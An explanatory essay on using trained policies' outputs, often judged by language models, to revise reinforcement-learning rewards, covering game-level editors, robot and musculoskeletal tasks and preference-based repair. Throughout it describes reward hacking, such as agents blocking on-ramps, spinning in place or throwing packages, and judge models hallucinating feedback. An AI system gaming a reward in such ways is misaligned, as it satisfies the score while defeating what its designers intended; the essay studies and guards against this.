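# Using a trained policy's outputs to revise its reward, and whether this catches misspecified rewards

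## How a reward is specified, trained on and revised

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions followed by high scores become more common. The designer expresses the goal mainly through the reward function, without supplying correct answers, and the function often scores something slightly different from what the designer meant.

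Designers usually correct a misspecified reward after training. They run the trained policy, compare its outputs with the goal, edit the reward function and train again. In recent years, researchers have used language models for parts of this cycle, called an output feedback loop. The models read the outputs and rewrite the reward code. Researchers disagree about whether these loops find the faults in a reward or only make the outputs look better.

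### Editing a game level for reward

Game level design provides a small example of how a reward is specified, trained on and revised. *PCGRL* (Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues, 2020) treats level design as a reinforcement-learning problem in which a program repairs a random level one tile at a time. In the simplest version, the program receives the whole grid and one location at each step, and either leaves that tile alone or replaces it. *PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a 16 by 16 grid of this kind to test a system in which a language model writes the reward. The tiles include floor, walls, a player, a door, keys, bats, scorpions and spiders. The program stops after three passes over the grid, or 768 steps.

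The grid at any moment is the state, and replacing a tile is an action. The policy is the part that training changes. Here it is a neural network that takes in the state and the current location and returns a probability for each action. One run from the random grid to the last edit is a rollout, or trajectory, and the finished level is its terminal state. A policy's output is anything it produces that a person can inspect, such as a finished level, a video of a walking robot or a written answer.

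After every edit, the reward function takes the old grid and the new one and returns a number. The return is the sum of these numbers over a rollout. Designers usually discount it by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. Training adjusts the policy to maximise its average return. Baek and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and train for 50 million steps, or about 65,000 levels.

What the designer has in mind is the design intent. In one of their stories the player has to get a key, meet a bat on the way, and leave through the door. A reward function has to express a story like that as arithmetic on tile numbers. They print an example that a language model wrote, with these terms:

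| Condition | Points | When they count |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one player, one key, one door | +10 each | Once, on the edit that achieves it; a later edit that undoes it loses them |
| At least one bat, one scorpion, one spider | +5 each | Once, on the same terms |
| More than three monsters of a type | −15 per type | Once, on the same terms |
| More than one key | −10 | Once, on the same terms |
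| No monster type above three | +10 | After every edit |
| Key less than 5 tiles from the player; key less than 5 tiles from the door | +5 each | After every edit |

No term in this function depends on walls. If a wall seals the key away from the player, the level can't be finished, but it earns as much as the same level with a clear path. The reward amounts are also unbalanced. The function gives 5 points once, for the first bat, but it gives the bonus for having few monsters after every edit, even when the level has none. Over a whole rollout, that bonus adds up to nearly 1,000 points after discounting. The best policy can collect both, but the 5 points for the bat are probably hard to distinguish from noise during training.

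### When a reward counts as misspecified

The reward that training actually uses is a proxy reward, because it stands in for the design intent. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, who correct proxies by asking people which of two rollouts they prefer, give a formal test for a bad one. Suppose there is a true reward r that scores every step as the designer would want, and write r̂ for the proxy. Let J(π) be the average return that a policy π earns under r. Let π\* be a policy that is optimal for r, and π̂ a policy that is optimal for r̂. The proxy is misspecified in that environment when

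J(π̂) < J(π\*).

Both sides of the comparison use the true reward, r, and the proxy only determines which policy is compared, namely the one that scores highest under it. A proxy can therefore pass even if its values differ greatly from r's, as when every reward is doubled. It can also fail despite agreeing with r almost everywhere, if the best policy under it leads to the cases where the two differ. In one driving task, for example, the proxy for traffic flow is average speed, which vehicles could maximise by blocking the on-ramps to a highway. Behaviour that earns high proxy reward but fails the design intent is called reward hacking.

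The level reward above does not depend on walls, so policies that leave the key reachable can tie with policies that seal it off. The result of applying the definition then depends on which of these policies we take as π̂. Either way, the reward is a problem for a designer, because nothing in it steers training towards playable levels.

Running the test requires r, which designers lack. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain why this is so for driving. The designer would have to combine progress, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, comfort and the effects on everyone outside the car into a single number. The weights depend on whose interests count. Passengers, regulators and nearby residents want different things, and what they want also varies by region. Knox and colleagues also found no research on measuring how well a candidate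 reward function serves those people.

Game levels are much simpler, and even there a written standard falls short. Baek and colleagues use a path-finding program to score finished levels. This score is a fitness function, used to compare rewards and not to train the policy. In the bat story, the program counts a bat as met if it lies within two tiles of the player's route, even if there is a wall in between. So the fitness function is also a proxy, closer to the intent than the reward in the table but still not r.

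In a toy world, someone can write down the true score and use it to test a proposed reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience to write a reward for a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible fed, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The researchers computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward and scored it by counting the steps the agent spent fed. For 53% of participants, the policy fell short in at least one layout of the food and water.

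One participant assigned a reward of 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1.0 for being both. The optimal policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, because 0.3 at every step adds up to more than the agent would get by going to the food, even though the ranking of the four conditions looks reasonable. Most of the experts (83%) rated each condition by itself in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

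### One bad level, several possible causes

Nobody who inspects outputs is looking at π̂. They are looking at whatever policy the training run delivered; call it π_t. Its shortfall splits into two parts:

J(π\*) − J(π_t) = [J(π\*) − J(π̂)] + [J(π̂) − J(π_t)].

The first bracket is the performance lost because the reward is misspecified, and the second is the performance lost by stopping short of the proxy's optimum. The policy's outputs give at best a rough estimate of their sum. The second bracket can be negative, because a half-trained policy may not yet have found the exploit that scores highest under its reward. Its outputs then make the reward look better specified than it is.

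If the trained editor keeps producing levels that no player can finish, the reward may be wrong, as with the function that ignores walls. More training on a wrong reward would not help and could make things worse.

A policy can also produce flawed outputs because it has not learned enough, even if the reward is fine. This is Khalifa and colleagues' best guess about some of the game levels their policies generated. For a simplified Zelda, the goal was a level with one player, one key, one door and a route of at least 16 steps. The policy that edited levels tile by tile made mostly good levels, but with routes that were too short. They suspect the random order in which it visited tiles, and they think longer training could solve the problem, since the policy was still improving after 100 million frames. Their levels for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, were often too easy, and they suggest both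 longer training and a stronger version of the puzzle-solving program on which the reward relied. Only the second remedy changes the reward, and the levels alone do not show which was needed.

An experiment can separate the two causes by holding the reward fixed and changing the learner. Booth and colleagues did this with rewards whose optimal policy was correct, at least in the easier layouts. With one of these rewards, agents trained with DDQN, a standard algorithm, averaged a total of 232,055 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes, while agents trained with A2C, another standard algorithm, averaged 107. Someone who saw only the A2C result would have had good reason to rewrite the reward. The difference persisted in 30 further runs.

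The fault can also be in the environment, either as a bug or as an ambiguity about what the policy can do. Baek and colleagues' description of their 16 by 16 editor is an example. Their main text lists five tiles that the policy can place (floor, wall and the three monsters). In an appendix, they count seven tile types but name nine, and make everything editable except the player and the door. If the main text is right, the policy can neither add nor remove a key, so the key terms in the reward cannot influence it. The appendix also puts the player and the door in opposite corners, about 21 tiles apart, so no key could be within 5 tiles of both. A judge (the person, model or program that compares outputs with the design intent) who has only the bad levels and the reward code will probably propose changing the code, which cannot produce a key if the policy has no action that places one.

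These causes run into one another. Take a reward of 1 for a finished level that fits the story and 0 for anything else. It should do well on the formal test, but a policy that starts with random edits might almost never earn the 1, and then it has nothing to learn from. Practitioners call such a reward sparse. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of published feedback loops on shared tasks, treats this tension as a central difficulty of the field: rewards that match the intent can be hard to optimise, and rewards that are easy to optimise can match it badly. The paper sets out the designer's problem as a search for the reward R that maximises

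E[F(A(R))],

where A(R) is the policy that a particular training procedure produces from R, and F is its fitness. Because the training procedure sits inside the formula, a reward can win this search by suiting the procedure and still be misspecified.

### How designers usually work

Most designers revise rewards by hand. They write a reward, train a policy, watch it, decide what looks wrong, change a term or a weight, and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that this is jokingly called "graduate student descent". When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. In the gridworld study, participants tried about four different rewards each in the hour they had. Half of them named a specific error at least once before making an edit, but some picked numbers more or less arbitrarily. Knox and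 colleagues think observed behaviour may justify measuring outcomes better, or changing a separate set of hints that speed up learning, but that designers should not otherwise keep tuning the reward until the agent performs well.

### Three views of what should check the reward

Baek and colleagues take the most optimistic position, that a language model can use the outputs to improve the reward. The model receives finished levels and the reward code, works out which part of the code led to a flaw, and proposes an edit. Nobody has to write down r, because the model compares the levels with the story directly.

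Other researchers still use a policy's outputs to revise its reward, but want people, or tests fixed in advance, to do the judging. In the experiments behind *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a vision-language model scored video clips whose camera angles hid the outcome that mattered, and people noticed the problem when they looked at the clips. The paper warns against relying on current models as the only oversight because they can hallucinate feedback, making claims about an output or its cause that the evidence does not support. If the reward is revised based on such a claim, the next policy trains on a reward that contains the mistake.

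A more basic objection is that a policy's outputs are the wrong evidence for judging a reward, whoever reads them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that training a policy on a learned reward cannot distinguish a reward that fails to match people's preferences from a training run that failed. It also reveals nothing about behaviour in a slightly different environment. *STARC* (2023) makes the same objection about distinguishing the two failures and adds that the procedure is very resource-intensive. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give a reason to expect trouble in new environments. Designers write a reward with certain training situations in mind, so it should be treated as evidence about what they want rather than a full statement of it.

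People who hold this view examine the reward itself. In one of the checks that Knox and colleagues propose, they take two trajectories that people agree in ranking and test whether the reward ranks them the same way. Applied to the level editor, this check would expose the missing walls without any training, but only if somebody thought to compare a sealed level with an open one. That is a weakness, since an output feedback loop might reveal sealed levels that no one had imagined.

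Much of the disagreement is about facts that experiments can settle. A judge can report a fault that the reward doesn't have (a false alarm) or fail to report one that it does have (a miss), and nobody can know how often either happens without measuring it. A judge who correctly identifies a bad level may still not be able to tell whether the reward, the training or the environment produced it. A good level doesn't show that the reward is correct, because a reward that ignores walls will sometimes produce a playable level by luck.

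The parties also want different things from the loop. A studio that needs better levels may only need fitness to rise from one round to the next. Someone who plans to train much longer on the same reward, or to use it in another environment, needs J(π̂) to equal J(π\*) under those conditions, and rising fitness does not show that it does.

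## The case for revising rewards from what the policy produces

The first argument for output feedback is that a policy's behaviour is hard to predict from the code of its reward. Even when the code is only a few lines long, its effect depends on how the terms add up over hundreds of steps, what the environment allows and which behaviours the training algorithm happens to find. In the gridworld study by Booth and colleagues, one participant's reward consisted of four numbers, yet the best policy under it drank forever. After training, a judge can see such effects in the policy's outputs. A language model that has both the outputs and the code can then look for the line responsible and change it.

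Some evidence suggests that reading a reward's code is a poor substitute for examining what the trained policy does. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system in which a language model writes and revises rewards for simulated robots. Ma and colleagues measured how closely its rewards correlated with those that experts had written for the same tasks. Most correlated only weakly but still trained better policies than the experts' rewards did, and a few that correlated negatively did much better. A reviewer who approved only rewards resembling an expert's would have rejected these. However, Ma and colleagues judged the policies by a fitness score, which they accept may not fully match what people want.

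Individual numbers are no easier to check by eye. Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, cite a language model that set a four-legged robot's torso height to 0.3 metres for a moonwalk. Its explanation, when prompted, was that the value was arbitrary and should be adjusted to the robot, so someone has to run the robot to find out whether 0.3 metres works.

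Other failures are hard to foresee from reading the reward but obvious in a video of the trained policy. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a simulated humanoid to stand behind a package and push it gently to a target. The robot trained on a reward produced by Eureka threw the package there instead.

### From finished levels to a new reward

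Baek and colleagues apply this argument to game levels. In their system, PCGRLLM, a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) writes a reward, a level editor trains on it, and the language model revises the reward based on the levels the editor produces. The cycle runs six times.

The model starts with an empty function that takes the grid before and after an edit and returns zero. It also receives a description of the editor, the number that stands for each tile, and the story. For the bat story, the prompt asks it to discourage other monsters and to avoid too many monsters or keys. Baek and colleagues leave out the level's size so that the model can't write code that works at only one size. The model sketches ideas for the reward terms and then writes the code.

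The next step, called self-alignment, happens before any training. An agent that acts at random edits one level, and the system records the reward after every edit. The model receives the mean, the standard deviation and the percentage of rewards that were zero, and adjusts the code. It is told to keep the logic and tune small things like weights, taking into account the scale of the rewards and how often they are zero. This happens five times per round. In a printed example, the mean was −647, the standard deviation was 503, and about 24% of the rewards were zero. The model raised the bonuses for bats, scorpions and keys, but it also raised several penalties, which would probably push the mean even lower.

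Self-alignment can catch a reward that is almost always zero, or one so large that training becomes unstable. It can't show what a policy will do once it has learned to pursue the reward, because it uses a random agent, which isn't pursuing anything. A reward given for every bat would look fine at this stage.

The editor then trains for 50 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. According to the published pseudocode, each round starts from an untrained network. This takes a lot of computation, 300 million steps for six rounds, but it keeps habits learned under an old reward from carrying over into the levels used to judge the new one.

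Once training ends, the policy edits new random grids, and the system collects only the finished levels. Discarding the intermediate steps loses little in level design, because players see only the finished level. It would matter a great deal for the humanoid, since a thrown package and a pushed package can end up in the same place.

The feedback step gives the model the levels (as grids of numbers or as images), the current reward code and the story. The model is prompted to review several levels, choose one common problem, explain why the reward causes it, and rewrite only the code at fault. Baek and colleagues limit the feedback to one point per round to reduce hallucination, although their printed example raises more than one. Changing only one thing also makes the next batch of levels a fairly direct test of that change.

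One weakness of the prompt is that it asks why the current reward is producing these levels and suggests only faults in the reward as answers: the reward may be too sparse, too high for placing a particular tile, or too complicated. It leaves out the possibility that the reward is fine and the policy needs more training, or that the editor has no way to place a key. A model that follows these instructions will therefore propose an edit even when the reward is not at fault. The best defence of the design is that a mistaken edit wastes only one round, because the failure will be visible in the next levels and the system can go back to an earlier reward.

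The system can go back to an earlier reward because it stores each one in an archive, along with its feedback and fitness score (an average over 30 levels). In the next round, it takes a reward and its feedback from the archive, and the model writes a new version.

### What ChatPCG lacked

PCGRLLM grew out of *ChatPCG* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024), which had self-alignment but no feedback from a trained policy. *ChatPCG* generated characters for a game in which a team of players fights a boss, by changing properties such as health, speed, range and damage. A language model first wrote down ideas for what would make a good team game, then turned each idea into a separate piece of reward code.

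The model then revised this code five times. For each revision, the system ran the reward on 20 rows sampled from 1,500 rows of game logs and gave the model the values that each piece of code returned. The logs came from real games played by simple scripted players, so they could show that a term was always zero or that it swamped the others. But no generator had yet trained on the reward, so the logs couldn't show what kind of characters it would lead to.

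The model had been told about giving players distinct roles, and self-alignment roughly doubled the score for this, from 0.20 to 0.40. But the average error from the 70% target win rate also grew, from 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.44 for characters generated at random. Baek and colleagues used a separate reward to control the win rate, so the larger error isn't strictly a fault in this reward. Still, a game designer would want to know about it, and ChatPCG had no step that could pass the information back to the model.

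### Which reward to revise

Revisions often make a reward worse, so it matters which version the model works from. PCGRLLM borrows three ways of choosing from research on how to prompt language models:

- **Chain:** the model always revises the latest reward.
- **Tree:** it revises the reward with the highest fitness so far, as long as that reward has fewer than two revisions already.
- **Graph:** it chooses in the same way as the tree, but it also sees the two best rewards so far with their scores, so that it can combine their good parts.

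Suppose the first three rewards score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and each is a revision of the one before. In round four, the chain revises the third reward, although it scored lowest, while the tree revises the second. If the tree's new reward scores 0.3, the tree revises that one next, because the second reward has used up its two revisions.

Going back requires a score, which in most of these experiments comes from the path-finding program described earlier. Baek and colleagues also tried having the language model score the levels, but this misled the search. The tree and graph versions therefore combine the language model's diagnosis with a test that people fixed in advance. Only the chain version can choose what to revise without such a test.

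### A constructed example with bats

In this hypothetical example, a designer wants a level where the player meets a bat on the way to the key and then leaves through the door. The player, key and door are fixed in place, and the policy can place floor, walls and bats.

The first reward gives +1 for each bat the policy adds and −1 for each one it removes. Without discounting, the return is the number of bats at the end minus the number at the start, so the best policy puts a bat on every tile it can edit. A judge can see at a glance that something is wrong with the level, and only one line of the code mentions bats. The loop works best in cases like this, where the designer forgot to set a limit, training made the omission obvious, and the repair is short.

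To cap the number of bats, the judge changes the reward so that it gives 1 point when the level comes to contain exactly one bat and takes the point back if a later edit changes that. The next policy leaves exactly one bat, but the reward doesn't depend on where the bat is or what surrounds it. If the bat ends up in a corner behind a wall, the player walks to the key and then to the door without meeting it.

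A judge that only counts tiles finds one player, one key, one bat and one door, and passes the level. The reward is still misspecified in practice, because it doesn't favour placing the bat where the player will meet it. A judge that traced the player's route would detect the problem, and could propose rewarding the bat only if it is on or beside the route.

The fitness score might not help here. In the formula that Baek and colleagues give for this kind of story, a level's score is the share of required monster types that the player meets. A level with one bat on the route and a level with twenty would both score 1, so adding the cap would not raise the score. The level with the sealed bat would score 0 if the bat were far from the route, but 1 if it were within two tiles of the route, even with a wall between them.

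Both faults were present in the finished levels, and the judge missed the second because it extracted too little information from them. Neither fault is therefore an argument against examining outputs in itself, and supporters of the loop can reasonably reply that the judge needs better evidence. Other systems differ mainly in what evidence they provide.

### Training statistics

Eureka uses numbers from the training run to revise the reward. In each of five iterations, GPT-4 reads the environment's source code and writes 16 candidate rewards, and the system trains a policy on each one. It keeps the reward whose policy has the highest fitness. GPT-4 then receives a text listing the fitness and the value of every term in that reward, recorded at intervals during training, and writes 16 new versions for the next iteration.

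The separate terms are useful because the fitness alone doesn't show what to change. If one term stays flat throughout training, the policy either can't affect it or hasn't learned to. If a term is much larger than the rest, the others may have little effect. A term that rises while the fitness falls may be rewarding the wrong thing. In one printed example, the original reward for a robot hand turning an object included the distance from the fingertips to the object as a positive term, so the hand got more reward by staying away. The revised term gives more reward when the fingertips are close. When Ma and colleagues gave the model only the fitness values, the average score on one set of nine robot tasks dropped by 28.6%.

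These statistics can't reveal a problem that affects neither the reward's terms nor the fitness, such as throwing the package. The fitness recorded that the package had arrived, and no term measured whether it was delivered gently, so the statistics showed no problem for the model to correct.

Lee and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing Eureka with their own system, which adds an analysis of rollout videos. On four humanoid tasks, their policies averaged 0.70 for following the instruction, against 0.47 for Eureka's, although Eureka's succeeded slightly more often. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the gap was much smaller, at 0.95 against 0.87. The scores for following instructions came from another vision-language model (a model that takes images or video as well as text), so they don't measure human judgment. But a larger gap on the humanoid tasks makes sense, because there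 are more wrong ways to deliver a package than to pick up a cube.

Ma and colleagues also addressed this problem by letting a person write the feedback. They taught a simulated humanoid to run using only a person's comments on its behaviour. A large majority of 20 people preferred the resulting gait to the one from the best automatic reward, even though the preferred gait was a bit slower. *Text2Reward* (2023) separates giving feedback from revising the reward more sharply. The person giving feedback sees the rollout video and the learning curve but none of the code, and the language model has to work out what to change. People who can't program can therefore use the method, but the model has to diagnose the problem alone, because the person can report that the robot dropped the cube but not which reward term encouraged it to.

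### Rollouts sorted into good and bad

A judge can also compare rollouts and check whether the reward scores the better ones higher. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, built this check into a system called CARD. CARD always trains a policy on the first reward and stores rollouts that succeeded or failed at the task. It then tests each revised reward on the stored rollouts before any training with it.

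For a rollout τ with |τ| steps, the test calculates the average discounted reward per step,

m(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t),

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t. The reward is order-preserving if the lowest m among the successes is higher than the highest m among the failures. In practice, CARD accepts a reward that gets at least about 80% of the comparisons right. If the reward fails, the language model receives the percentage and the details of two rollouts, and tries again. If it passes, a policy trains on it, and the model then receives training statistics like Eureka's along with step-by-step values from the best and worst rollouts.

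Sun and colleagues describe a robot learning to unlock a door. After the first training run, the model changed the weights, added a term for turning the lock and dropped one that it had never implemented, but none of this had any effect. The comparison with stored rollouts then indicated that successes should receive more reward than failures. The model removed the turning term, added a bonus of 10 for completing the task and changed the reward for gripping, and the success rate rose significantly. The comparison showed the model which outcome the reward was supposed to favour, which the training statistics had not.

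The test can still miss a misspecified reward because it compares average reward per step, while the policy maximises total reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step while opening a door and finishes in 50 steps, which ends the episode. Another robot hovers by the handle for 200 steps at half a point each and never opens the door. The success has the higher average, so the reward passes the test, but hovering earns 100 points in total and opening the door earns 50. Discounting at 0.99 per step narrows the totals to about 43 and 40, so hovering still earns more. Sun and colleagues use averages because long failures can build up large totals, but those totals are what the policy is trained to maximise. The gridworld participants made much the same mistake when they rated each condition by itself.

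The test also depends on where the labels come from. CARD's benchmarks supply a success signal, so throwing the package would count as a success, and any reward that gives a high enough score to success would pass the test. The comparison can expose only faults that separate the rollouts labelled good from those labelled bad.

Zeng and colleagues instead have a language model rank the rollouts. (They call this self-alignment too, but it is a different procedure from PCGRLLM's.) The model writes the form of the reward, and a policy trains on it. After the model ranks sampled rollouts, the system finds pairs that the reward ranks in the opposite order and refits the reward's numerical parameters to agree with the model. Language models are better at ranking than at giving exact numbers. The fitting method also tolerates some mistakes, which matters because Zeng and colleagues found that the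 model constantly misranked rollouts that differed only slightly.

The model receives a description of these rollouts rather than the rollouts themselves. The system builds this description automatically from the variables in the reward code and their values, so it leaves out anything the reward code has no variable for. If the reward has no variable for walls, for example, the model can't identify a sealed bat as a problem.

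### Video

Video avoids this problem because the camera doesn't depend on the reward code. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses video to design rewards for a simulated human body with 206 joints and 700 muscles. It is hard to specify in advance how such a body should walk, but fairly easy to see when it walks badly.

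Their system, MoVLR, uses a planner instead of training a policy in the usual sense. The planner searches for movements that score well under the current reward, which takes five or six minutes instead of hours or days. A vision-language model compares the new video with the best one so far and keeps whichever fits the description better. It is then prompted to critique that video by assessing whether the body completed the task, what was wrong with the motion, and which reward terms to add or reweight. The prompt includes an instruction to set aside fine details until the body can do the basic task. A second language model turns the critique into a few small changes to the code.

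Soedarmadji and colleagues tested what the video contributed by running the same loop with either text summaries of the rollouts or four still frames from each video. Still frames can show bad posture, but not an uneven rhythm or a slow loss of balance. Policies trained with full video walked furthest on flat, sloped and rough ground. They also beat policies trained with an expert-written reward, except with a simulated ostrich, where they fell slightly short.

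They also have some evidence that these rewards work outside the conditions of the loop. With a reward developed on flat ground, the body walked 2.41 metres over rough ground, compared with 2.76 metres with a reward developed there. For a body with weakened leg muscles, the transferred reward did slightly better than one developed for that body (5.12 metres against 4.8). A reward for pouring from a bottle also worked when they replaced the planner with reinforcement learning. These results are encouraging, but distance walked in ten seconds is a crude measure.

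Video doesn't capture grip force, muscle effort or anything hidden behind an obstacle. Lee and colleagues partly make up for this by pairing the video with a log of reward values. In one run, their humanoid leaned its chest against the package and shoved. The model identified the leaning from the video and used the log to confirm that hand contact was weak (0.14 at one point and 0.25 a little later). It then rewrote the reward to multiply forward motion by the contact of whichever hand was touching less, so pushing the package forward with one hand off it earned nothing. Over the whole run, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

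The instruction printed with this example asks the robot to maintain contact with the package. It doesn't mention hands, and leaning also keeps contact. The model added the hands when it split the task into steps. The designer probably did mean hands, but the loop was enforcing the model's guess about the intent.

Soedarmadji and colleagues expect the loop to filter out mistaken critiques, because a bad revision usually fails to improve the motion, so the system rejects it. They also repeat each assessment several times, which should deal with random errors but does less about consistent ones, since the same vision-language model writes the critique and decides whether the result is better.

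The two faulty levels in the bat example show how much depends on the evidence:

| Evidence | Level full of bats | One bat behind a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Reward values from a random agent | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |
| Value of each reward term during training | Bat term keeps rising, which looks like progress | Bat term reaches its maximum, which looks like success |
| Stored levels labelled good or bad | Caught if a crowded level is among the bad ones | Caught only if somebody has labelled a level like this as bad |
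| Tile counts | Caught | Missed |
| Picture of the finished level | Caught | Caught if the judge traces the player's route |

### Diagnosis or search

A rising score doesn't prove that the model has connected the outputs to the right line of code, because a system that writes many rewards and keeps the best one can improve without making that connection. Eureka queries the language model 96 times per run by Sun and colleagues' count, so some of its progress must come from the number of attempts. But revision also contributes, since Ma and colleagues found that two iterations did better than a single batch of 32 first attempts.

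In Lee and colleagues' experiments, reusing the best policy so far raised Eureka's score for following instructions on two tasks only from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding video analysis as well raised it to 0.82, which suggests that the diagnosis helped. But when their full system wrote only one new reward per round, it scored 0.46 and succeeded 20% of the time. With eight per round, it scored 0.84 and succeeded every time. So even with good evidence, a single diagnosis often led to a poor revision, and the system needed several attempts to find one that worked.

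Other researchers are trying to rely less on search. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tries to identify why a generated reward failed and fix it in as few iterations as possible, mainly on small grid-based tasks. CARD makes three queries per run and uses about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. CARD matched or beat Eureka on all 12 of its robot tasks.

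A loop that diagnoses faults in a reward also needs a way to detect when none remain. Sun and colleagues found that two revisions were enough for most tasks. A third helped with hard tasks such as unlocking a door, but considerably worsened performance on two others, pressing a handle from the side and turning a tap. They suspect that the reward was already good and the model made unnecessary changes.

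## The case for having people or fixed tests judge the outputs

A language model that writes a reward and then judges the results can make the same mistake in both steps. When Lee and colleagues' humanoid leaned on its package, the model interpreted contact as contact with both hands and rewrote the reward to match. If the designer had wanted a one-handed push, a model that judged the next video by the same interpretation would have passed the wrong behaviour. An independent judge, either a person who knows the design intent or a test someone wrote before the loop began, is less likely to make the same mistake.

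A person can object to behaviour nobody anticipated, but has time to review only a few rollouts. A program can apply the same check to thousands of outputs, but it measures only what its author thought of.

### Marking what went wrong

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system called ITERS. It stops training at intervals and shows a user the ten rollouts that score highest under the current reward. This choice is sensible because behaviour that exploits a fault in the reward should be among them. The user marks the start and end of any stretch that looks wrong and explains the objection by pointing to a feature of the state or to the actions, or by writing a rule.

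The explanation allows the system to learn from few marks. ITERS makes 10,000 copies of each marked stretch, keeps whatever the user called important, and randomises the rest. If the user objects to a car that keeps changing lanes and points to its sideways position, the copies all weave in nearly the same way but differ in everything else. A neural network, R_s, learns from these copies to predict how often the user has marked behaviour like this. In the next stage of training, the policy receives

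r_t = R_env(s_t, a_t) + λR_s(the last few states and actions),

where R_env is the original reward and λ sets the strength of the feedback. R_s acts as a penalty, and it grows if the user marks the same behaviour again.

Gajcin and colleagues tried this on three rewards that each left something out. In a small gridworld, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for each step forward, but turning was free. Reaching a goal three squares away therefore scored about −2, so the agent did better by spinning on the spot. ITERS corrected this with an average of 3 marked stretches. It needed about 4 for a stock-management task whose reward left out delivery costs, and about 123 for a highway task whose reward didn't penalise lane changes, where weaving through traffic can take many more forms than spinning.

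These numbers come from experiments in which a program played the user. In the stock task, the program's explanation was a rule against ordering more than five times a week, which is almost the missing reward term. A real user who could state that rule could probably have added it to the reward by hand, although they might not have thought of it before seeing the orders. The experiments show that ITERS can turn correct feedback into a useful penalty, but not how often people would notice the problem or explain it correctly. Gajcin and colleagues left a user study for later.

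The strength of the penalty, λ, also mattered. On the highway, only the largest of three values reduced lane changes enough, while in the gridworld the largest value worked less well than the second largest. The researchers could compare each setting with an agent trained on the true reward, but a designer would have to choose λ by watching the policy.

### Repairing a reward through comparisons

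In ITERS, the user has to find the fault within a rollout. Watching two rollouts and saying which is better may be easier, especially if the problem is spread over the whole run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such comparisons in a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR).

The designer supplies a proxy reward r̂ and a reference policy, which might follow hand-written rules or imitate a few demonstrations. PBRR leaves the proxy as it is and learns a correction g, so that the policy trains on

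r̂(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where s is the state, a the action and s′ the state that follows. A suitable g always exists, because it can be the difference between the true reward and the proxy. Learning it should take less data than learning a whole reward if the proxy is wrong about only a few of these transitions.

The correction g starts at zero. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and collects k rollouts from that policy and k from the reference policy. A judge compares each of the trained policy's rollouts with each of the reference policy's, for a total of k² comparisons. PBRR then fits a new g to all the comparisons collected so far.

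The reference policy makes the comparisons more informative. In one test task, an agent should water all the tomatoes in a grid by visiting them. The proxy also rewards visiting a sprinkler, which only makes the tomatoes look watered, so the best policy under the proxy goes to the sprinkler and stays there. An earlier method, Residual Reward Modeling, also learns a correction, but from comparisons between the trained policy's own rollouts. Those rollouts all went to the sprinkler. The judge preferred the ones that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward around those few tomatoes. The next policies stayed in that part of the grid and never reached the tomatoes at the top.

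### Why PBRR prefers to lower rewards

PBRR fits g by minimising a loss with three terms:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are unrelated to the λ in ITERS. In each comparison, τ_w is the rollout the judge prefers and τ_l is the other. R(τ) is the discounted return of a rollout τ under the corrected reward, and g(τ) is the part of that return that comes from the correction.

The first term makes the corrected reward agree with the judge:

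L_pref = −Σ log σ(R(τ_w) − R(τ_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

It is large when the reward ranks a pair the wrong way round and shrinks as the preferred rollout moves ahead. This is the standard loss for learning a reward from preferences. (The paper's printed version omits the minus sign.)

The second term applies to D⁺, the pairs that the original proxy already ranks correctly:

L⁺ = the average over D⁺ of g(τ_w)² + g(τ_l)².

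This term penalises any correction to either rollout's reward, so that g doesn't disturb parts of the proxy that seem to work. A correct ranking is only weak evidence that the individual rewards are right, but without this term, g could change them for no reason.

The third term applies to D⁻, the pairs that the proxy ranks incorrectly:

L⁻ = the average over D⁻ of g(τ_w)².

To fix the ranking, g could raise the reward of the preferred rollout or lower the reward of the other one. L⁻ penalises only corrections to the preferred rollout, so it discourages raising that rollout's reward.

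A simplified case from the paper's appendix, with numbers added, shows the advantage of lowering rewards rather than raising them. Suppose the policy makes a single choice among four options, and the proxy gives them 10, 1, 3 and 8 points. The fourth option is really the best and the third is second best. The policy trained on the proxy takes the first option, the reference policy takes the third, and the judge prefers the third. If g raised the third option above 10, the next policy would copy the reference. If g instead lowers the first option below 3, the fourth has the highest reward, and the next policy takes it after a single comparison.

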